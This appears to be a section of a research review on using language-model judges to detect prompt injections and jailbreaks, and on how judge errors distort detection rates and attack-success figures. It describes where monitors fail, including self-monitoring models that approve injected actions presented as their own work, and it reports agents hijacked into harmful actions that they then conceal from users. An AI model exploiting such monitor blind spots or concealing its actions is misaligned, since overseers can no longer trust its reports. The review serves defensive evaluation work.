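Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often all the models fail together. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models tested were wrong, while a statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but Chen found a gap in the same direction on harder mathematics problems. An operator with a panel of judges should therefore count the attacks that all of them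 miss, which requires a labelled set of attacks.

Frequent disagreement between judges doesn't show that they complement each other. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges labelled chatbot responses as harmful or safe. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for one pair of judges and 0.03 for another, barely more agreement than chance. Judges that disagree this much may catch different harms, but they may also define harm differently, or one of them may be bad at the task.

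### The same model as agent and judge

An attack that fools an agent doesn't always fool a judge that uses the same model. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both on AgentDojo, the model followed many of the injected instructions as an agent but recognised nearly all of them when its only task was to look for them. These attacks were fixed, so we can infer little from this result about attackers who target the shared model.

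Using the same model as agent and judge can be a bigger problem when the judge reviews what the agent did. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. They presented the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had done earlier in the current one. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, presenting a code change that followed an injected instruction as the model's own work made the model five times as likely to approve it.

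The bias also made it harder for models to tell good work from bad. When models rated their own code in a fresh conversation, they separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared as the model's earlier message and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single message. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

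The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Khullar and colleagues point out that testing a self-monitoring agent on other models' actions can therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

Developers can avoid most of this by running the judge in a separate conversation that presents the action as text to assess. An input judge should be less exposed anyway, because outsiders wrote most of what it reads. It could still encounter the agent's own work, for example when the agent rereads a file it wrote.

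A fresh conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' exam answers, and found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge. If a judge would make the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct.

### Combining judges on attacks

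Le and colleagues at GovTech ran the most direct test of combining LLM judges, using prompts typed to chatbots rather than tool outputs. They combined up to four of their judges by taking a weighted average of the scores. They searched for the weights and threshold with the highest F1 on four fifths of the 929 prompts, then tested them on the remaining fifth. They did this five times, using each prompt for testing once.

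| Combination | Number tried | Best F1 | Number that beat their best smaller combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 5 | 0.880 | n/a |
| Pair | 10 | 0.896 | 4 |
| Three judges | 10 | 0.901 | 2 |
| Four judges | 5 | 0.899 | 0 |

The gains are small. At these scores, catching one more of the 159 attacks raises F1 by roughly 0.0035, so the best trio's advantage over the best pair amounts to one or two attacks. Some of the best pair's and trio's lead may also be luck, because they were the top scorers among ten candidates.

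Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting signals from the extra models, but overfitting could also explain them. The search could give an unhelpful judge a very low weight, so an extra judge shouldn't do much harm on the prompts used to choose the weights. A lower F1 on the other prompts suggests that the search fitted the weights too closely to the roughly 127 attacks it had to work with. Simple rules with fixed weights might do better on so little data, but the published results don't include any.

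The best pair was GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, both from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 paired with Google's Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 alone. As in the test by Gorbett and colleagues, a model's maker was a poor predictor of which models it would work well with.

*Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on attacks against agents from combining an LLM judge with different kinds of detector. The system, SCOUT, has seven fast detectors, including a list of text patterns, several simple statistical classifiers and a trained language model. For each input, a small model predicts which detectors will be right, based on how they did on similar past examples. Those detectors vote, and if the vote is close, SCOUT normally sends the input to GPT-4o.

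They tested it on 255 attacks and 195 benign inputs. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 30 | 4 | 656 s |
| GPT-5.1 judge | 43 | 14 | 659 s |
| DeBERTa trained detector | 59 | 64 | 9 s |
| SCOUT | 16 | 14 | 395 s |

SCOUT missed about half as many attacks as GPT-4o alone and took less time, but it raised more false alarms. If 1% of inputs were attacks, about 12% of the inputs SCOUT flagged would be real attacks, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. SCOUT would suit a system where a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

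The two LLM judges had similar weaknesses. GPT-4o missed 21% of the attacks in the benchmark's "tool" category and GPT-5.1 missed 24%, while neither missed any direct attacks. The DeBERTa detector caught every attack in the tool category, which makes it a useful complement there, but this is partly because it flags so many inputs, including a third of the benign ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many attacks both LLM judges missed.

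Liu's results on BIPIA suggest how a well-chosen pair could work, because the Qwen judge and the small detector Sheltron had nearly opposite weaknesses. The judge caught most of the code attacks, while Sheltron caught most of the task-relevant attacks and 88% of the targeted attacks. Liu did not test the pair, but flagging a text if either one flags it should catch most attacks in four of the five groups, with a false-positive rate of at most 2%. It would still miss most of the fifth group, the unrelated harmless tasks, which both usually missed.

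### Judges that argue

Models can also debate an input before a judge decides. In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), one copy of a model argues that a text is benign, another argues that it is an injection, and a third reads both arguments and gives the verdict. The paper compares this setup with a single judge that reasons and decides by itself, using three small open models.

The table shows results for 5,000 injected emails from the LLMail competition and about 330 prompts from NotInject, a collection of harmless texts that contain words common in attacks.

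| Model | Detection, single judge | Detection, court | False alarms, single judge | False alarms, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, the court raised fewer false alarms than the single judge but missed many more attacks. The tradeoff was especially poor for Llama, whose detection rate fell by three quarters while it raised only about 4 fewer false alarms per 100 harmless prompts. Phi did better with the court on the emails, but on a separate set of jailbreaks, all three models caught fewer attacks with the court than with the single judge.

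Wu and Maslowski noticed that the single judge often seemed to settle on a verdict at the start of its answer, while the court's judge discussed both possibilities. They suggest that this makes the court more cautious about calling a text an attack, but also more dependent on how well the model reasons. A shared weakness may also contribute, since a model that doesn't recognise an injection is unlikely to argue the prosecution's case well, while the defence can always offer an argument. Wu and Maslowski also adjusted the prompts on only 19 examples and only with Gemma, so better prompts might change the results for the other two models.

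Debate did help in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where a critic and a defender argued about jailbreak cases before the final decision. Small models agreed with the reference labels more often with this method than with an ordinary judging prompt, and the version built on Qwen3-14B did best with three rounds of debate. The system also screened out refusals and cleaned up the responses before the debate, but removing only the debate made the results worse. The system graded chatbots' responses to jailbreaks, so the critic could point to harmful content the chatbot had produced, whereas a judge of an agent's inputs has to decide before the agent has done anything.

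## What happens when a judge's labels are taken as the truth?

Anyone building a collection of attacks has to decide which texts are attacks, and a language model can label thousands of them far more cheaply than people can. Chen and colleagues, for example, used the votes of three language models to choose which web pages went into *BrowseSafe++*. Developers then train new detectors on such collections and score the detectors against the same labels. If the judge mislabeled a text, a new detector can learn the mistake, and repeating it will be scored as correct.

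### How an error reaches the next detector

Suppose a collection has 9,000 benign texts and 1,000 attacks. Of the attacks, 800 give the agent blunt commands and 200 read like ordinary requests from a colleague. A judge labels the blunt attacks correctly but labels the other 200 benign. Two developers then test their detectors against the judge's labels.

| Detector | Measured detection rate | Measured FPR | True detection rate | True FPR |
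|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only the blunt attacks | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Flags every attack | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 0% |

The second detector is perfect, but it gets the worse score because the test counts its 200 extra catches as false alarms. A detector trained on these labels would probably end up like the first one, because it would learn to treat polite requests as benign.

Random errors in a judge's labels do less damage than errors with a pattern, because a detector can't learn a rule from them, but they still distort its test score. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting made-up statements, notes that developers often use LLM judges to label training data. It provides several sets of flawed labels, some with random errors and some with errors that depend on the text, so that researchers can study how each affects training.

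SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the summary of a 2026 talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a pipeline in which such errors could spread. The model screens prompts and predicts whether each is harmful, what its goal is and how that goal is disguised. Bolloju's team started with almost no real attacks, so they generated harmful prompts for a list of goals and disguises and used an automated judge "to keep the labels honest".

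Once the model is running, attacking agents keep writing new prompts and sending them to it. The team adds confirmed misses and wrongly blocked legitimate prompts to the training data. A retrained version replaces the old one only if its detection rate does not drop and its false positives stay within a set limit.

This is the developers' own account, and the summary gives no error rates. The release check should stop a retrained model that is clearly worse, but its result depends on the labels used to compute the two rates. With a false-positive budget of 1%, the check would reject the perfect detector in the example above. The summary also doesn't say whether people or a model confirm the misses. If the same judge confirms them, an attack that fools both the judge and the detector will never reach the training data, no matter how many such attacks the agents write.

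### Keeping only the labels that two models agree on

Having a second model check the first model's labels can reduce errors. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, did this to train a detector for systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote and labelled 5,233 examples, each with a user's question and a retrieved text. A 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model then labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 95% of the examples, and Rai trained the 0.5-billion-parameter detector only on those.

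On test examples where the two models agreed, the detector caught 99.4% of attacks with a 2.6% false positive rate. But keeping only those examples removed many of the hardest ones. The full test set included 120 pairs in which the same sentence appears once in a suitable document and once as an injection. For instance, a command to delete earlier output belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news story. The two models disagreed on 11% of the test examples, compared with 4% of the rest of the collection, and removing the disputed examples broke up about half of these pairs.

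Rai therefore also tested the detector on all 120 pairs, using labels based on how each pair was built. It got both halves right in 75% of the pairs, which is less favorable than the 99.4% but still much better than the 54% for ProtectAI's trained detector, which saw only the retrieved text. Checking whether two models agree helps catch careless labels, but the models can make the same errors, and a test limited to examples they agree on will tend to be easy.

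Training also narrowed what the model flagged. Rai tested it on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of texts with false facts meant to produce wrong answers. The model flagged 14.3% of them before training and 0.7% after. Like the false records in Liang and colleagues' *Emerging* set, these passages contain no instructions, so Rai considers them out of scope. Still, someone who knew only the 99.4% figure might expect the detector to catch them.

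### Reported attack success

Judges also decide whether an attack worked. In jailbreak research, a judge usually reads the chatbot's response and decides whether it is harmful. Researchers report the share of attacks judged successful and use it to compare attacks and defences.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such verdicts against 6,642 human labels. The verdicts came from four safety classifiers built on language models: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. All four judged models' responses rather than an agent's inputs. The responses came from four open models, which the researchers had attacked with five methods, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

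On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers' average accuracy was under 60%. It varied with three things:

- The attack mattered. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack method.
- So did the model under attack. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without any disguise, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.
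- The subject mattered too. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, though some of that gain is built in, because the researchers chose the requests by the classifiers' accuracy on them.

These near-chance figures may understate the classifiers' accuracy on chatbot responses in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the study, and those responses were probably harder than usual for the other judges too. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are obvious refusals and StrongREJECT flags the other 100. A second judge that correctly classifies all the refusals and 55 of the flagged responses has an accuracy of 95.5%, but a study like this one would measure 55%.

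The selection makes sense for finding false alarms, but it also means that the study can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The researchers left out unflagged responses because most attempts end in a refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget.

The paper's class percentages are also reversed. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts appear to be assigned to the right classes, because the paper reports that the number of responses falls with each step from 1 to 5. The two harmless levels must therefore contain at least two fifths of the total, or about 2,657 responses, so 1,437 can't be the harmless count. So by the human labels, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged in this sample were false alarms.

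False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 and the errors are independent, 1,000 refusals have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the judge's errors were corrected and the lowest afterwards.

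That correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, so it can only lower the rate. A full correction would also account for missed successes:

true share = flagged share × precision / TPR

Suppose a judge flags 60% of responses with a precision of 40%. Multiplying the two gives 24%, the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful. If the judge also misses a fifth of the harmful responses, the true share of harmful responses is 30%. The published corrections don't adjust for missed responses, which would require labels for some of the unflagged ones. They are good evidence that false alarms inflate some success rates, but the corrected rates may be too low.

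Two audits included both kinds of response. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge labelled many refusals as compliant but few compliant responses as refusals, which suggests that it overcounted successful attacks more than it missed them. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate: Temporal Logit Observability for LLM Safety Failures* (2026), two human raters labelled 240 responses and, even after discussion, classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times. Both did well above chance, even though the researchers had deliberately included many cases on which judges disagreed.

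A wrong success label harms decisions about which attacks are dangerous and which defences work. It does less harm in a collection meant for training input judges, because a failed attack is still an attack.

### Estimating the number of attacks

The share of inputs that a judge flags is not the share that are attacks, because the judge misses some attacks and flags some benign inputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If π is the true share of attacks, then

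flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that this requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR. Suppose a judge flags 600 of 5,000 inputs (12%) and has an FPR of 5%. The table shows the estimates for four possible detection rates, with counts rounded.

| Detection rate | Estimated share of attacks | Attacks | Caught | Missed |
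|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4% | 368 | 368 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.3% | 467 | 373 | 93 |
| 50% | 15.6% | 778 | 389 | 389 |
| 20% | 46.7% | 2,333 | 467 | 1,867 |

All four rows fit the same 600 flags, so an operator can't tell how many attacks there were without knowing the judge's detection rate on the attacks now arriving. A benchmark result can't supply that rate, since Liu's Llama judge caught 78% of attacks on one benchmark and 8% on another at the same 1% FPR. If that judge flagged 3% of an agent's inputs, 2.6% of the inputs would be attacks at the first detection rate and 27% at the second.

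The correction works well when the error rates are known. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge of ordinary answers with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. They used 1,000 test answers, plus 200 labelled answers to estimate the two rates. The 95% intervals calculated from the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true share, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

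The share of positives can differ between the labelled examples and the new data, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error rates can differ even without an attacker. A Mistral model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Its TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 on one model's answers but by only 0.09 on the other's. Since the formula divides by this difference, a small error in the flagged share or the FPR becomes about 11 times larger in the second case. In one comparison, reusing error rates from one model's answers made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Attackers make the problem worse because they have a reason to look for attacks that the judge misses more often.

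When attacks are rare, the FPR matters just as much. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool outputs with 10 injections, the judge flagged about 106. With the correct FPR of 1% and detection rate of 57%, the formula correctly estimates 10 injections. If the FPR is estimated at 0.9%, the formula gives about 30, and at 1.1% it gives a negative number. Measuring a 1% FPR to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 40,000 benign examples. Software could generate that many clean tool outputs, but they would be useful only if they resembled the agent's real traffic.

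A judge that flags almost nothing gives little information about how much it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that looked for defects, not attacks, in the work of a live transaction agent. The judge recognised about a fifth of the known types of defect, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. If a judge never flags a certain kind of attack, the formula can't reveal that kind either.

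A judge can get the total nearly right and still mislabel many individual items. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules and language-model classifiers to scan 31,132 skills for security weaknesses, including careless code, and flagged 8,126 (26.1%). On 200 skills labelled by people, the scanner had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 27% of the skills are weak, which is close to the flagged share, but the scanner wrongly flagged about 1,100 sound skills and missed about 1,500 weak ones. Training labels taken from its verdicts would include all those errors.

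### Human labels on both sides of the verdict

The most direct alternative is to have people label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged inputs. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the 600 flagged inputs in the earlier example and find 130 attacks. They also check 200 of the 4,400 unflagged inputs and find 4. The estimated total is

600 × 130/200 + 4,400 × 4/200 = 390 + 88 = 478 attacks

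This estimate doesn't rely on error rates from a benchmark, because the reviewers labelled the same traffic, but it is still imprecise. With 4 attacks in a sample of 200, the number of missed attacks could plausibly be from about 24 to 222, which puts the judge's detection rate between about 64% and 94%. Even if the reviewers had found no attacks among the 200, there could still be more than 60 in the unflagged inputs.

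Studies of injections on the public web have mostly reviewed only the pages that their searches matched. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases common in injections and added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. Two reviewers examined the 31,206 matches, labelling similar ones as a group, and confirmed 15,387 as injections. The search had a precision of about 49%, with many false matches in tutorials and articles about injections. Since nobody reviewed pages without a match, the study gives a minimum number of injections in the data but can't estimate the total.

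Google searched archived web pages for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and then people checked the results. The number of malicious injections it found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google acknowledges that the search could miss unusual wording. Part of the rise could therefore reflect a change in the phrases attackers chose, and the count could fall even as attacks increased if attackers switched to new wording.

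People, like LLM judges, can mislabel attacks if they don't know what the user asked for or what the agent is allowed to do.

### Planted markers and forbidden actions

A tester can avoid the labelling problem by planting the attacks. Because the tester knows where each one is, a missed attack counts as a miss even if every judge would call it benign. Liu's replay of AgentDojo tasks and Rai's matched pairs both worked this way. A planted attack can also ask the agent to repeat a harmless marker, such as a random string, so that software can check whether the string appears in the agent's reply or tool calls.

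Planting attacks gives reliable detection rates for the attacks the tester thought of, but it can't show how many real attacks arrive or whether they resemble the planted ones. A harmless marker can show whether the agent follows stray instructions, but not whether it would do something damaging. An agent that has stopped using its tools would pass many such tests, so testers also need to check that it can still do its normal work.

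Software can also check directly whether an agent took a forbidden action, so no judge has to interpret the agent's reply. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a simulated email agent that knows private details such as a passport number. An attack succeeds if the agent sends the details to the attacker's address and fails if it only summarises the email.

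Some kinds of success are hard to check this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the large hijacking competition that CAISI also reported on. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user. Software checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios. In 34 scenarios, including the two without an action check, an LLM judge scored the agent's final reply on points such as whether it concealed the attack. Each score had to exceed 7 out of 10.

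Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. They then built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks. In most scenarios the action check guarantees that the agent did something harmful, but the judge could still keep an attack out of the benchmark by wrongly deciding that the agent's reply gave it away.

Action checks measure whether an attack succeeds against one agent, but an attack that fails there may work on another. Of the competition's 67,634 submissions, 8,648 succeeded. Using success as the label would train an input judge to treat the other 87% as benign, even though people wrote them to hijack an agent. Like permission controls, action checks also miss harm in the agent's text, so someone still has to compare the agent's summaries with the originals.
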